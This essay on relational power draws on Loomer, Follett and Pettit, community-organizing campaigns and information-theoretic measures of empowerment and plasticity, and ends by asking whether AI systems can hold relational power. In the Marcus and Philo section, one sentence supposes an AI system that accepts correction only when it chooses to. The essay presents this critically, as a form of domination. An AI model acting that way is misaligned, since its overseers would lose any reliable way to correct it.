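
Loomer's complaint about preconceived goods still depends more on the direction of influence than on its means, since it applies to a persuader as much as to a kidnapper. But the means matter for separate reasons. The kidnapped banker has a serious grievance that the propagandist's readers lack, and he would still have it if the kidnapper listened to him and became wiser as a result.

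Kopas noticed that people often equate relational power with persuasion, and she warned against using persuasion as a "velvet glove" over a fixed purpose. She also denied that persuasion is an emotional appeal by the "powerless" to others' sympathy. She redefined it as something "inherent in relations themselves", which no individual ego exercises, so by her definition the propagandist does not persuade anyone. She did not separate the means of influence from its direction.

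This preserves the link between relational power and persuasion, but it leaves no ordinary word for what a skilled propagandist does. It seems simpler to keep the usual meaning of "persuade" and ask persuaders whether anything others told them could change their purpose. If the honest answer is no, Kopas's warning applies to them even if they speak gently.

### Follett's power-with

Mary Parker Follett contrasted one-way power with mutual power half a century before Loomer, though he does not mention her in the lecture. In a sentence quoted in Seapoint Center's *15 Quotes by Mary Parker Follett*, she observed that power usually means power-over, the power of one person or group over another. She proposed "power-with" as an alternative, calling it "a jointly developed power, a coactive, not a coercive power". Community organizers also use this pair of terms.

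In *The New State* (1918), Follett used an example to explain how people influence each other. A says something, and a thought arises in B's mind. Follett held that this thought is a mingling of A's idea and B's. When A's idea comes back from B, it has changed slightly or greatly.

She then added more people, so that A's ideas change because of what B and C say and also because of how B gets on with everyone else in the group. Ruth, for instance, might change her plans for the mill exhibition because she sees a retired weaver relax while talking to Sam, even if neither of them mentions it to her. Loomer says less about this because his main examples of mutual influence are pairs, such as a husband and wife or an actor and an audience.

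Follett later called this process circular response, and it is a central theme of her book *Creative Experience* (1924). The Follett Foundation describes it as the reciprocal dynamic in all real interaction between people, which would therefore include bad relationships. Suppose a guard shouts at a prisoner, the prisoner sulks, and the guard shouts louder because of the sulking. Each is responding to a response he helped cause, but they have not developed any power jointly. People therefore have to achieve power-with through more than circular response, much as Loomer's relational power is more than the fact that everyone is related.

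Follett called power-with "coactive, not coercive", and so tied the direction of influence to the means of exerting it, as Epperly did. Her contrast does not fit the propagandist well, because he has power over his readers but neither coerces them nor develops anything with them.

Follett's account of control improves on Loomer's. He excluded control from relational power and classed control over nature as unilateral. Follett wanted people to ask how they could get control of a situation "all together" instead of how to control each other. If Helen and the villagers worked out together how to deal with the spring floods, they would be controlling the river without controlling each other. This is easier to act on than Loomer's advice, because most groups have something they need to get under control.

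### The master who listens

In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends a view of freedom that raises a more serious difficulty for Loomer. He draws on the republican tradition of political thought, which runs from ancient Rome to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England and America. Its writers held that people are unfree if someone else has an arbitrary power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. Pettit calls this domination. A power is arbitrary, in his sense, if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests that the other person avows or would readily avow.

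Domination and interference can therefore occur together or separately. A mugger both interferes with and dominates his victim. A kindly slave owner may dominate his slaves without interfering with them. A fair law interferes with people but does not dominate them if its makers are forced to follow the common interests of those who live under it.

Pettit thinks living under a kindly master is worse for freedom than living under a fair law. The historian Quentin Skinner, as Pettit reads him, treats domination and interference as equally opposed to freedom. Pettit's main argument against Skinner is that the republican writers ranked domination as worse. Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". The quotation is good evidence of what Sidney believed, but it doesn't settle whether he was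 right.

Suppose Marcus, a Roman landowner, owns Philo, who keeps his accounts. Over twenty years Philo teaches Marcus Greek, argues with him about philosophy, and talks him out of selling slaves away from their children. Marcus becomes gentler and more thoughtful, and he knows he owes this to Philo. Marcus has never struck or threatened Philo. Judged by how they influence each other, they seem to belong in the same part of the table as Ruth and Sam, but Marcus could sell Philo tomorrow and nobody could stop him.

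Marcus listens to Philo because he wants to. If he grew bored or bitter and stopped, Philo could do nothing about it, so Philo's life depends on Marcus's mood, however good that mood has been. An AI system that accepted correction only as long as it chose to would leave people in a similar position. Pettit's point is about what the stronger party could do, which even a complete record of Marcus and Philo's conversations would not settle.

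Someone can also have unilateral power without dominating anyone. A popular preacher may move his congregation for thirty years and learn nothing from them. Loomer would object to this one-way influence, but Pettit would have no reason to, because the congregation is free to leave at any time.

### The relational reply and the checks it needs

A defender of Loomer can reply that Marcus is less open than he looks. Loomer wrote that sustaining a mutual relationship does not include "management, control, or domination", and that its aim is to enlarge everyone's freedom to give and to receive. Philo cannot speak freely to a man who can sell him, so Marcus hears only some of his opinions. If Marcus listened better, he would probably realise that Philo wants to be free, and if that moved him enough, he would free Philo. While he keeps Philo, he is closed to the most important thing Philo could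 tell him. If Marcus exercised relational power to the fullest, he would therefore stop being a master.

This is a good reply, and it adds to Pettit's definition by explaining what domination does to a conversation. But it makes Philo's freedom depend on Marcus becoming a better man. Marcus might understand what Philo wants, feel it keenly, and still refuse because he has debts. Loomer granted that actual relationships fall far short of his ideal, and Philo needs protection most when Marcus falls short of it.

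The reply therefore has to include checks that do not depend on the stronger party's goodwill. No check would make it acceptable for Marcus to own Philo, so in their case the remedy is to abolish slavery. Checks can do more for the live-in maid and her employer. Suppose he has started to listen to her and has changed a good deal because of what she tells him. She would still need:

- somewhere else to live and enough money to leave;
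- a right to refuse some demands, whatever he thinks of her reasons;
- a tribunal that he did not choose, which can hear her complaints and overrule him;
- protection from dismissal for complaining.

He must also be unable to cancel any of these on his own. Otherwise he could grant them all as favours and take them back when she used them, leaving her in much the same position. Pettit notes that domination varies with how easily someone can interfere, how arbitrarily, and over how many choices, so even a partial set of checks would help her somewhat.

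The right to refuse reduces the power of the maid's employer. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the opportunity to carry out one's own will "even against resistance". *Some Reflections on the Moral Reality of Social Power* points out that a stronger party does not meet this condition if the weaker one can block what it wants, even though the stronger party keeps its advantage. The maid would still be poorer than her employer and still work in his house, but he would need her agreement on some matters.

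These checks are coercive, since a tribunal orders the employer to pay the maid's wages rather than persuading him to. Pettit accepts that even a fair law reduces people's choices, but he distinguishes this from subjecting them to a master. He quotes Locke's remark that a law which hedges people in only from "Bogs and Precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. If relational power worked only by persuasion, the tribunal would be a departure from it. On Loomer's distinction, the tribunal may instead support relational power by making it safe for the maid to tell her employer what she thinks.

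A tribunal can also make him answer her complaint, but it cannot make him care about it. He may pay what he owes and stop talking to her, which would end the mutual part of their relationship. That would be a loss for her, though probably a smaller one than having no way to get her wages.

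## Relational power against unilateral opponents: the case of community organizing

A tribunal can protect the maid only if somebody has set one up, and employers rarely do that voluntarily. The same difficulty arises whenever people who want a mutual relationship face someone much stronger who does not. Loomer raised it at the end of his lecture, when he asked whether people could sustain relational power against "perhaps overwhelming unilateral power", but he left the question open.

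He had two reasons for doubt. The first was that higher forms of life may survive less well than simpler ones. A sensitive organism may need protection from rough surroundings, while a stone needs none and outlasts any person. He quoted Whitehead's remark that "the art of persistence is to be dead". The second was that goodness does not always win people over, and people of large size may instead enrage smaller people, who then become more destructive.

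The comparison with stones shows that something can last a long time without being worth much. It does not show that cooperative people lose to domineering ones, since cooperation can make a group stronger.

Mesle had similar doubts. Someone who opens up to another person cannot make that person respond in kind, and may not have enough size to overcome the other's unilateral power. But he thought relational power tends to spread, since anyone who gains from what others give has a reason to help them flourish. He believed nations could practise it without giving up their own interests, because those interests depend on the interests of other nations, though he admitted he had no solid example of such a nation.

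Community organizations are easier to study. Some have taught relational power for decades while dealing with officials and companies that would rather ignore them. Loomer mentioned the best-known American organizer, Saul Alinsky, who insisted that people in power listen only to those with enough political "clout" to make them.

### How Loomer's terms reached the organizers

Alinsky and others founded the Industrial Areas Foundation (IAF) in Chicago in 1940. It is now a network of local organizations whose members are institutions, mostly congregations, rather than individuals. In *A Second Look at the Industrial Areas Foundation*, Ball (2008) counted about 65 such organizations in the United States, with almost 3,000 member institutions.

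Edward Chambers, who worked under Alinsky, summed up the early method as "pick a target, mobilize, and hit it". In *Roots for Radicals*, Chambers and Cowan describe how the network later reversed the order. Organizers now connect people first and let the issues emerge from those relationships.

Ernesto Cortes, who trained with the IAF in Chicago, developed this approach in San Antonio, Texas, in the 1970s. In his lecture *A New Democratic Politics*, Cortes (2000) contrasted unilateral power, "the power of popes and kings", with relational power, which "means not only acting on, but being acted on". The terms and the definition are Loomer's, though Cortes did not name him there. Ball cites both the lecture and a paper Cortes gave in 2002.

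Cortes added that relational power requires "calculated vulnerability". The word "calculated" suggests that people should think about how much to reveal and to whom, a question Loomer said little about. Cortes also taught the network's Iron Rule, which is never to do for people what they can do for themselves. Helen broke this rule when she chose a school for the villagers, who could at least have decided what they needed.

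### From a half-hour conversation to a public meeting

Organizers start with one-to-one meetings. An organizer asks someone to meet for about thirty minutes and tries to learn what that person cares about and why, using short questions such as "How come it matters?" The other person can question her too, and may ask who pays her and whether she is running for office. Chambers and Cowan tell organizers to be ready to reveal their own concerns and frustrations. If the meeting goes well, they should arrange another rather than let the first run on.

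In one of these meetings, an organizer asked a shy woman why she took risks that other people avoided. She said that as a girl in North Carolina, she and her sister had sat in the front pew of a Catholic church where black people had to sit at the back. The ushers carried them to the back on three Sundays and gave up on the fourth. An organizer who hears a story like this learns much more about what the woman might be willing to do than a survey would have revealed.

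The method takes a lot of time. Between 1995 and 1997, organizers and early leaders held 9,000 to 9,500 of these meetings, or about ninety a week, to build an organization called United Power in Chicago. Chambers thought a quarter of the meetings were duds.

After meeting individually, people gather in small house meetings to find problems they share. In *The Ability to Act*, Bretherton interviewed Robert Hoo, who leads the IAF's Los Angeles affiliate. Hoo's organization asked people at house meetings what they did when they got sick. Some said they queued outside a public clinic at five in the morning because it gave no appointments. A group can do something about a clinic's appointments much more easily than about health care in general.

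Next, members work out who can make the decision they want and what might move that person. They call this a power analysis. In Las Vegas, Hoo's colleagues wanted a law against child sex trafficking, but realised that state legislators would never pass it if the casinos united against it. They found they had a connection to one casino president, who agreed to support the bill and persuade the others to stay neutral.

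Finally, members hold a public meeting, often in a church. They tell their stories, present their research, and ask an official to make a specific commitment. Afterwards they negotiate the details and check whether the official has kept the commitment. Member institutions pay dues, so the organization can afford its own staff and does not depend on the people it tries to influence.

### San Antonio and Milwaukee

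In the early 1970s, floods regularly killed people in San Antonio's Hispanic neighbourhoods, where an all-white city council had neglected the streets and sewers. Residents organized through their Catholic parishes and founded Communities Organized for Public Service (COPS) in 1974. The group soon brought 500 people to a council meeting. Linda Davila, who belonged to a parish youth group at the time, recalled in Religion News Service's *In San Antonio, a pioneer of modern faith-based community organizing* (2025) that they won a $40 million bond to deal with the flooding.

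San Antonio now elects its council by district, which gives those neighbourhoods more say than the old citywide elections did. COPS also began a job-training program, Project QUEST, that organizers adopted as a model for other cities, according to the Texas Observer's *Love and Power*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people came to its fiftieth-anniversary meeting and secured new commitments from political and business leaders. Jon Taylor, a political scientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, described COPS to Religion News Service as a "nagging conscience" for the mayor and council.

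The bond figure is one member's memory from half a century ago, and other people and events probably also helped bring about district elections. But the organization still gets commitments from the city's leaders after fifty years, which is good evidence against the idea that relational groups cannot last. Not all such groups have done so well. *The Antidote to Authoritarianism*, published by People's Action Institute, a different organizing network, discusses how basic skills have weakened in community-based organizations.

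The Milwaukee affiliate, Common Ground, launched publicly in 2008, during the foreclosure crisis. It had member churches in Sherman Park, a neighbourhood with many abandoned houses. Members went door to door, listed the empty properties, and found out which companies held the mortgages and which of those had been willing to work with residents.

Several years later, the Milwaukee Bucks basketball team was about to be sold, and the new owners stood to benefit from a plan to spend $250 million of public money on a stadium. Common Ground did not strictly oppose the plan, but wanted an equal sum for playgrounds and playing fields. Common Ground learned through its power analysis that one of the prospective owners also ran Nationstar Mortgage, which held many of the subprime mortgages in Sherman Park. He needed public goodwill for the stadium, so he was unusually easy to embarrass.

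Gordon told Bretherton that the pressure on this man was meant to get "several million dollars" to keep people in their homes and repair houses. He said the wider campaign renovated dozens of properties and helped restore the local housing market. These are an organizer's own estimates, and Gordon joined the network only in 2016, years after the Sherman Park campaign began. House prices recovered in much of the United States after the crisis, so the market might have improved anyway. It is easier to credit the campaign with the repaired houses than with the whole neighbourhood's recovery.

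### Mutual among members, forceful with outsiders

Hoo defined power as the capacity to act and "to compel a reaction from other people". Loomer would probably not have used "compel" to describe relational power. Common Ground wanted money for Sherman Park both before and after it met the mortgage executive, and it did not try to work out with him what they might both come to want. If nothing he said could have changed its aim, its power over him was unilateral.

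Some of the network's other dealings are bargains. Another affiliate, Valley Interfaith, agreed to support a tax increase proposed by the mayor of McAllen, Texas, only if some of the money went to schools and libraries. Both sides could accept the deal without changing what they cared about, so Loomer would have called the relationship external.

Relations among members are closer to what he had in mind. Organizers often ask people about their self-interest, but point out that "interest" comes from Latin words meaning "to be between". Hoo said that when people from the west side of Los Angeles get to know people from the south and east sides, their sense of their own interests changes. Pearl Ceasar, a nun who has worked with COPS for forty years, told Religion News Service about a San Antonio parish whose members used to avoid the nearby public housing because they feared the people there.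 She said that had changed within a few years of COPS's founding.

Even these relationships are not fully mutual. Chambers and Cowan advise organizers to hold one-to-one meetings only with leaders, meaning people who can "deliver" their followers, and to look for talent rather than friends. This treats people partly as means to a larger organization. Letting members choose the issues is a safeguard, because it prevents the organizer from deciding the organization's purpose in advance.

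The IAF deliberately combines openness among its members with pressure on outsiders. Ball notes that Mark Warren's study of the IAF, *Dry Bones Rattling*, lists "tactics combining confrontation with negotiation" among the organization's principles. Loomer never claimed that openness alone would move a determined opponent, and his view of employers was much the same as Alinsky's view of people in power. The IAF's practice therefore doesn't refute him, even though members' openness to each other seems to get results only when they use it to force concessions from someone else.

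Chambers learned early that openness may achieve little. One night in 1959 he visited a man who was known for throwing bombs to keep black families out of a white Chicago neighbourhood. The man had put whiskey and a pistol on the kitchen table. Chambers argued that violence only frightened white mothers into selling their houses. Three more men came in, and when one of them turned on him, Chambers said that a local priest, who also wanted to keep black families out, was paying him, and offered to phone the priest at once. The men eventually let him leave, and he checked under his car for bombs for the next two weeks. The priest's name, rather than his own willingness to talk, probably protected him.

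The organizers do add an account, missing from Loomer's theory, of how weaker people can get a stronger party to deal with them at all. Gordon calls this "recognition" and says it is the first fight in any campaign. A council that has never listened to a neighbourhood cannot have a mutual relationship with it. Five hundred people at a meeting can make the council listen, which may or may not lead to a better relationship.

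But recognition differs from intimacy. Bretherton recalled that two mayors of London, Boris Johnson and Ken Livingstone, would ask organizers to call them by their first names. He and Hoo thought such friendliness helps politicians avoid public accountability. Hoo said people should judge a mayor as they judge a surgeon, mainly by whether the mayor does the job. He would be satisfied with a mayor who keeps her promises but never reveals her feelings, whereas Loomer would have been disappointed in her.

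The network also disagrees with Loomer about sacrifice. Ball observes that its idea of love deliberately excludes self-sacrifice that gets nothing in return, the kind Loomer's suffering servant shows. An organizer might well have told Nell to stop phoning her sister every Sunday and find out what would give Grace a reason to talk. The IAF has adopted Loomer's account of mutual influence, but not his view that the larger person should carry the greater burden.

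### A campaign that changed when pressure failed

Some organizers think the network's tradition relies too much on pressure. In *‘Midwife for Power’*, Piñeros Shields (2021), an organizer for more than 25 years, argues that Cortes encouraged relationships among members mainly so that they would trust each other enough to confront outsiders. She describes a campaign by HAKI, her name for a network of forty Christian and Jewish congregations in the northeastern United States.

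In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, HAKI's members decided to ask their city's police to take training in implicit bias, or prejudice people do not know they have. They wanted officers and residents to train together. Their clergy gave the police chief accounts of officers stopping drivers without good reason and a study that ranked the city among the ten worst in the state for racial profiling. He replied that his own figures showed no profiling.

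The figures disagreed because the police compared traffic stops with the city's whole population, while the study compared them with the people who drive. The second comparison is better, since poorer residents are less likely to own cars. HAKI understood this but could not persuade the chief. He agreed to attend a public meeting, then withdrew because a flyer asked people to "fill the church to show our power!" At a later meeting he heard more testimony but still refused the training.

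Instead of applying more pressure, which would have been the usual next step, about thirty members met and wrote down as many questions as they could about why the chief had refused. One was why they didn't hold the training themselves and invite the police.

To make that invitation sincere, HAKI's members had to explain why they needed training too. In April 2016, 25 of them met the chief, his deputy and six other officers. A white nurse, a black Baptist minister and a Latina immigrant each described a time they had unintentionally acted in a racist way. Then they invited the police to join them. The chief accepted, and the next day he offered to hold the training at police headquarters. When someone later asked what had changed, he said, "You saw us as human beings."

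This is close to what Loomer hoped for. The members had changed how they saw themselves and the police, and the chief changed his answer. The members also took the risk Mesle described, since the chief could have used their admissions to argue that residents were as much to blame as his officers.

Other explanations are possible. The second request was easier to accept because the chief no longer had to admit that his department had a particular problem. He was also among a few dozen people rather than in front of a packed church. Eighteen months of pressure may also have made him glad of an easy way to agree. Piñeros Shields took part in the events she describes, though the chief read her account and said both sides had "deescalated".

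HAKI kept using pressure afterwards. In 2020 it organized marches and the city's first hearing on racism, with three hours of testimony. In 2021 the police agreed to wear body cameras, and the mayor set aside $500,000 for an unarmed crisis team. The results Piñeros Shields lists are mostly training, agreements and money, and do not include a fall in racial profiling. Her case suggests that openness can restart a stalled campaign, but it does not show that openness would have worked without the earlier pressure.

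### Criticism of what organizers can change

*Under-Connected* (Stauffer, 2025) reports that other critics find organizing in Alinsky's tradition male-centred, white-dominated and merely reformist. Several of the largest networks have revised how they deal with race, gender and power. They are also coming to see a leader as someone who holds relational power, not just someone with followers. This partly answers the objection to Chambers's choice of whom to meet.

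Gordon accepts that organizing leads to compromise. A campaign against banks that refuse to lend in poor neighbourhoods might end with specific banks making a specific number of loans there. That is less satisfying than ending the practice, but residents can check whether they got the loans.

In *Power in a minor key*, Samanani (2021) is more hopeful about reform. He spent twelve months with organizers from Citizens UK, a British organization in the same tradition. He argues that their familiar language about power, which can seem to accept the existing order, helps them bring very different people together and change dominant ideas from within. In London, for example, Albanian refugees and secondary-school students campaigned together for police reform.

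Karlberg and Smith (2026), in *Rethinking Power and Resistance*, argue that people need a wider conception of power than the adversarial one that debates about how to achieve social change usually assume. HAKI's invitation to the police supports their argument. The mortgage executive is a harder case for it, because Common Ground could pressure him only while he wanted the stadium.

In all these campaigns, the stronger party was open to public pressure or needed something from the public, such as votes, money or cooperation. Chambers met a much harder case in South Africa in 1986, when Archbishop Desmond Tutu complained that President Botha refused to meet him. Chambers replied that if Botha recognized Tutu, he might have to recognize all the other black South Africans, which apartheid did not allow. He said Tutu should have gathered 10,000 black South Africans outside the cathedral on the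 day of his installation. Botha might then have agreed to a meeting or sent the police.

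## Can an artificial agent have relational power, and can it be measured?

Loomer developed his account of power to describe people, who have experiences and are changed by them. President Botha refused to meet Tutu, but a meeting might have changed him. An AI system can influence millions of people and respond to what they type. Whether this could ever be relational power depends partly on whether a thing needs experience to have an internal relation to anyone.

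### What process philosophers think of computers

Several process philosophers have denied that computers feel anything, although Whitehead attributed some kind of feeling to everything real.

Griffin (1998), in *Unsnarling the World-Knot*, distinguished two ways small things can make up a large one. A rock is an aggregate. Its atoms may each have a trace of experience and spontaneity, but nothing unifies them, so their spontaneity averages out and the rock as a whole feels nothing. A dog is what Griffin, following Hartshorne, called a compound individual. Its brain cells give rise to a further series of experiences, which is the dog's mind. The mind takes in what the cells feel and then influences the body as a unit.

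Griffin thought computers had no more unified experience than rocks, because he held that experience becomes richer only in stages. A human mind draws on brain cells, which draw on the smaller structures inside them, which draw on large molecules, and this series took about four billion years to evolve. A computer has no such intermediate levels. Griffin did not object to silicon as such, and he allowed that life on other planets might use different elements from ours. But he thought that to have a mind, a machine would need something like a brain, with billions of parts as rich in experience as living cells. Such a machine, he thought, would be so unlike a computer that it would need another name.

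This verdict does not depend on how clever a computer is, so the abilities of current AI systems do not refute it. But evolution shows only that minds can arise from living cells, which is weak evidence that they can arise only that way. Griffin also held that people should decide whether a thing is a compound individual by asking whether its behaviour seems to require a central agent with some spontaneity. Someone who has watched an AI system plan and finish a day's work might well conclude that its behaviour does.

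A defender of Griffin could reply that engineers build computers to keep any spontaneity in the parts from affecting the result. Granville Henry and Robert Valenza make a related point in Whitehead Research's *Computer Science*. One common kind of memory chip stores a 1 as an electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The computer reads any sufficient charge as a 1, so small leaks don't affect the computation. All that matters is whether the chip's states match those of an abstract mathematical machine, and in a working computer they match exactly.

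Henry and Valenza conclude that a computer, considered as a computer, is only a set of measurements. In Whitehead's theory, exact measurements capture only sharp patterns, which people abstract from a vaguer experience of being affected by things. Measurements leave out experience and creativity, so Henry and Valenza reason that a computer as such has neither.

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "as such". A complete list of the neurons that fire in Maria's brain would also leave out her experience, but it would not show that she has none. In a note, Henry and Valenza suggest that one might compare private experience to the physical states of the chip that the computation ignores. They also accept that readers may reject their argument. If Whitehead was right about measurement, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody could establish that a machine has experience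 by examining its program alone.

More recent process writing is divided. In Footnotes2Plato's *It from Bit from Chit* (2025), the process philosopher Matthew Segall and his guest Robert Prentner agree that experience is more basic than space, time or matter, and so does not emerge from computation. Prentner still thinks AI systems might give people a new way of relating to a fundamental field of consciousness. *Process-Oriented AI*, a York University dissertation, uses Whitehead's philosophy to rethink AI design in response to the biases of current systems. That project could succeed whether or not AI feels anything.

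*Co‑Intelligence and the Ethics of Alignment* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion that draws on Cobb among others, is more hopeful about machines. It describes alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable aims, as "mutual transformation", and treats AI systems as "potential participants in shared moral learning".

### A strict reading and a functional reading

On a strict reading of Loomer, only a subject that takes others into its experience can have an internal relation to them. Griffin wrote in *Panexperientialist Physicalism and the Mind-Body Problem* that things with no insides can have only external relations. He was criticizing the materialist picture of particles, but the reasoning also applies to a computer if the computer as a whole experiences nothing. Such a computer would have no relational power, however well it responded to people.

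Such a machine could come closer to pure unilateral power than any tyrant, since it would influence people without being changed by them at all. But Loomer's definition of unilateral power also requires that the agent have its own purposes. If the machine has none, the power belongs to the people who build and use it. They can still have relational power with each other through the machine, as they can through a telephone.

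On a functional reading, relational power does not require experience. It depends on whether other people's input changes what a system aims at and does. This reading is closer to Loomer than it may seem, because an internal relation is one without which a thing would be different, and that definition does not include experience.

Suppose Ruth, the museum historian, uses an AI research assistant to search the mill's records. She objects that it keeps looking for machines and ignoring the weavers. On the functional reading, the assistant has some relational power if her objection changes what it looks for from then on and it uses its earlier findings to suggest something she had not considered. If it only apologises and carries on as before, it has none. A thermostat has none either, because the temperature of the room changes what it does but not its target temperature.

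The functional reading leaves out one reason Loomer valued relationships, which is that they enlarge everyone in them. If the assistant feels nothing, only Ruth is enlarged. But it keeps what matters most to people who have to live with a powerful system, which is whether they can change what it does. They can investigate this without first settling whether machines have experiences.

### Measuring influence in bits

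Information theory can measure part of what the functional reading requires. In Footnotes2Plato's *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence*, Segall warns against moving from a helpful model to the claim that the world itself is "just information processing", an example of what Whitehead called misplaced concreteness. The measures below are also models, and they leave out a great deal.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

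*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If Ben always reports the result of a fair coin toss truthfully, his report carries one bit of information about it. If he is wrong 11% of the time, it carries about half a bit, and if he is only guessing, it carries no information.

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the maximum mutual information between its inputs and outputs, over all ways of choosing the inputs. A driver who can reach any of eight towns, and can tell which one she has reached, has three bits of empowerment. If she has only enough petrol to reach two of them,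 she has one bit.

Empowerment therefore depends on what an agent could do rather than on what it usually does, as domination does in Pettit's account.

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, added a corresponding measure of how far an agent's observations can shape its actions. They could not use mutual information alone, because it is symmetrical. If two people's remarks match, the mutual information between them is the same whichever person is copying the other.

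They built on a quantity called directed information, which takes account of the order of events. At each step, it counts what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. Over *n* steps it is:

*I*(*A* → *O*) = the sum, for *i* from 1 to *n*, of *I*(*A*₁…*A*ᵢ ; *O*ᵢ | *O*₁…*O*ᵢ₋₁)

Empowerment is the largest value of *I*(*A* → *O*) among the ways the agent could act. Plasticity is the largest value of *I*(*O* → *A*), the same quantity in the other direction, among the environments the agent might face. An agent that does the same thing whatever it observes has zero plasticity. Without the maximum, the same quantities measure the influence between one particular agent and one particular environment. Abel and colleagues also generalized the formula to cover any stretch of an agent's history.

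Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Both sides send and receive signals, so either can count as the agent. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, each is the other's environment, and Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice. So an agent has no empowerment over something that ignores it. This fits Loomer's view that nobody can sustain a mutual relationship alone.

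The second result is a limit on the two quantities together. For one agent and one environment over the same *n* steps:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ *n* × log₂ *k*

where *k* is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. (The printed theorem has *b* − *a* in place of *n*, which is one too few for an interval that includes both its ends. The proof supports *n*.) The limit holds because the influence in the two directions adds up to the total mutual information between the actions and the observations, and that cannot exceed the amount of information either sequence can hold.

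Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse has plenty to observe and no control. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the light shows the mouse only what it has just done. In the rooms in between, the light depends partly on the lever and partly on the random process.

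They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This resembles the process philosophers' claim that the most concrete real things can both act and be acted on. But a thermostat would count as an agent by this test, and Griffin would have called it an aggregate.

### Two robots with lamps

Suppose two robots, Red and Blue, each have a lamp that can be on or off. In each of four rounds, Red sets its lamp, then Blue sees it and sets its own. With four rounds and two settings, the limit is 4 × log₂ 2 = 4 bits.

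In one version, Red tosses a fair coin each round to set its lamp and ignores Blue. Blue only copies what Red's lamp shows. One bit of information passes from Red to Blue each round, and none passes back.

In another version, each robot tosses its own coin in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3, each repeats what the other's lamp showed in round 1, and in round 4, what it showed in round 2. Two bits now travel in each direction.

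In a third version, both robots toss coins in every round and ignore each other.

| | Red's empowerment | Red's plasticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red acts, Blue copies | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Both act, then both copy | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Both ignore each other | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

These figures describe the robots' actual behavior, without taking the maximum. Blue's figures are the same with the two columns swapped, so when Blue only copies, it has four bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

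### Does the trade-off contradict Loomer?

Loomer thought that the capacity to influence and the capacity to be influenced strengthen each other. The theorem might seem to contradict this, since Red can reach four bits of empowerment only by giving up all its plasticity.

But the theorem limits how much influence one pair can exert and receive during one stretch of time, not what they are able to do. A teacher can be an excellent speaker and an excellent listener, even though she cannot do both fully in the same ten minutes. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment. Loomer's claim is about this kind of sequence. If Sam listens to Ruth on Monday, what he learns may make him more persuasive on Tuesday.

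Influence and responsiveness can rise together even within one stretch of time if they start below the limit. Red and Blue would gain both if they stopped ignoring each other and began to alternate. The limit also rises when each side has more ways to act and more to notice. If each lamp could show four colours, the limit would be eight bits, and the alternating robots could have four bits of each. Loomer said something similar about people of greater size.

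*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives direct but modest support to the idea that the capacities help each other. It considers an agent that can learn everything about a target only under conditions that do not arise by themselves, so the agent needs some influence to bring them about. For example, a nurse may be able to find out why a patient cannot sleep only by moving him somewhere private, because he will not talk in front of the ward. The proof requires only that the agent's influence be greater than zero, so it does not show that more would always help. It also concerns how influence helps an agent learn, whereas Loomer was more interested in how listening leads to influence.

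The trade-off also supports one of Loomer's criticisms of unilateral power. When Blue only copies, Red can learn from Blue's lamp only what Red has just done. A ruler whose courtiers only repeat what he says likewise learns nothing new from them, even if power has not dulled his interest in other people. Abel and colleagues advise designers to balance plasticity and empowerment, since an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to steer.

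### What the measures miss

Neither measure shows whether influence is welcome. A blackmailer's demand and a friend's advice may each carry one bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that its formula for empowerment contains no goal, so the formula counts outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. A choice of eight radio stations gives a prisoner three bits of empowerment. Control over whether his cell door is open would give him only one, though he would surely prefer it. Over a longer period the door would count for more, because it leads to other places, but the formula would still not reflect that he wants to go home. This matters a good deal for proposals to make human empowerment a goal for AI.

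Empowerment also includes only effects that the agent can later observe. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects which parts of the future count, and a different sensor can give a different result. If a teacher changes a pupil's life and never hears of it, the change adds nothing to her empowerment, but Loomer would have counted it as influence.

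Plasticity also misses some influence. If a mother comforts her son every time he cries, her care shapes him deeply, but it adds nothing to his plasticity because her response is completely predictable. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that any fully deterministic environment gives this result, since the measure counts only responses to things that could have gone otherwise. They suggest that measuring changes in an agent's memory or beliefs would help.

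A more serious problem for the functional reading is that their main measure concerns actions rather than aims. The deer hunter has high plasticity, although his aim never changes. They also describe a variant that measures how observations affect an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. This is closer to what Loomer had in mind, but the hunter could switch from stalking to lying in wait and still want to shoot the deer. A better test of an AI system would measure how people's objections affect its aims. Researchers would have to infer those aims from its behaviour in many situations, including ones where its old aims and its apparent new ones would lead to different actions.

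The measures also do not show whether an agent keeps its identity. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity can reach the limit by using an agent that copies whatever it sees, much as Blue does. The most plastic agent in their theory is therefore very like soft wax. It lacks the second of Mesle's three abilities, to make something of its own out of what it receives.

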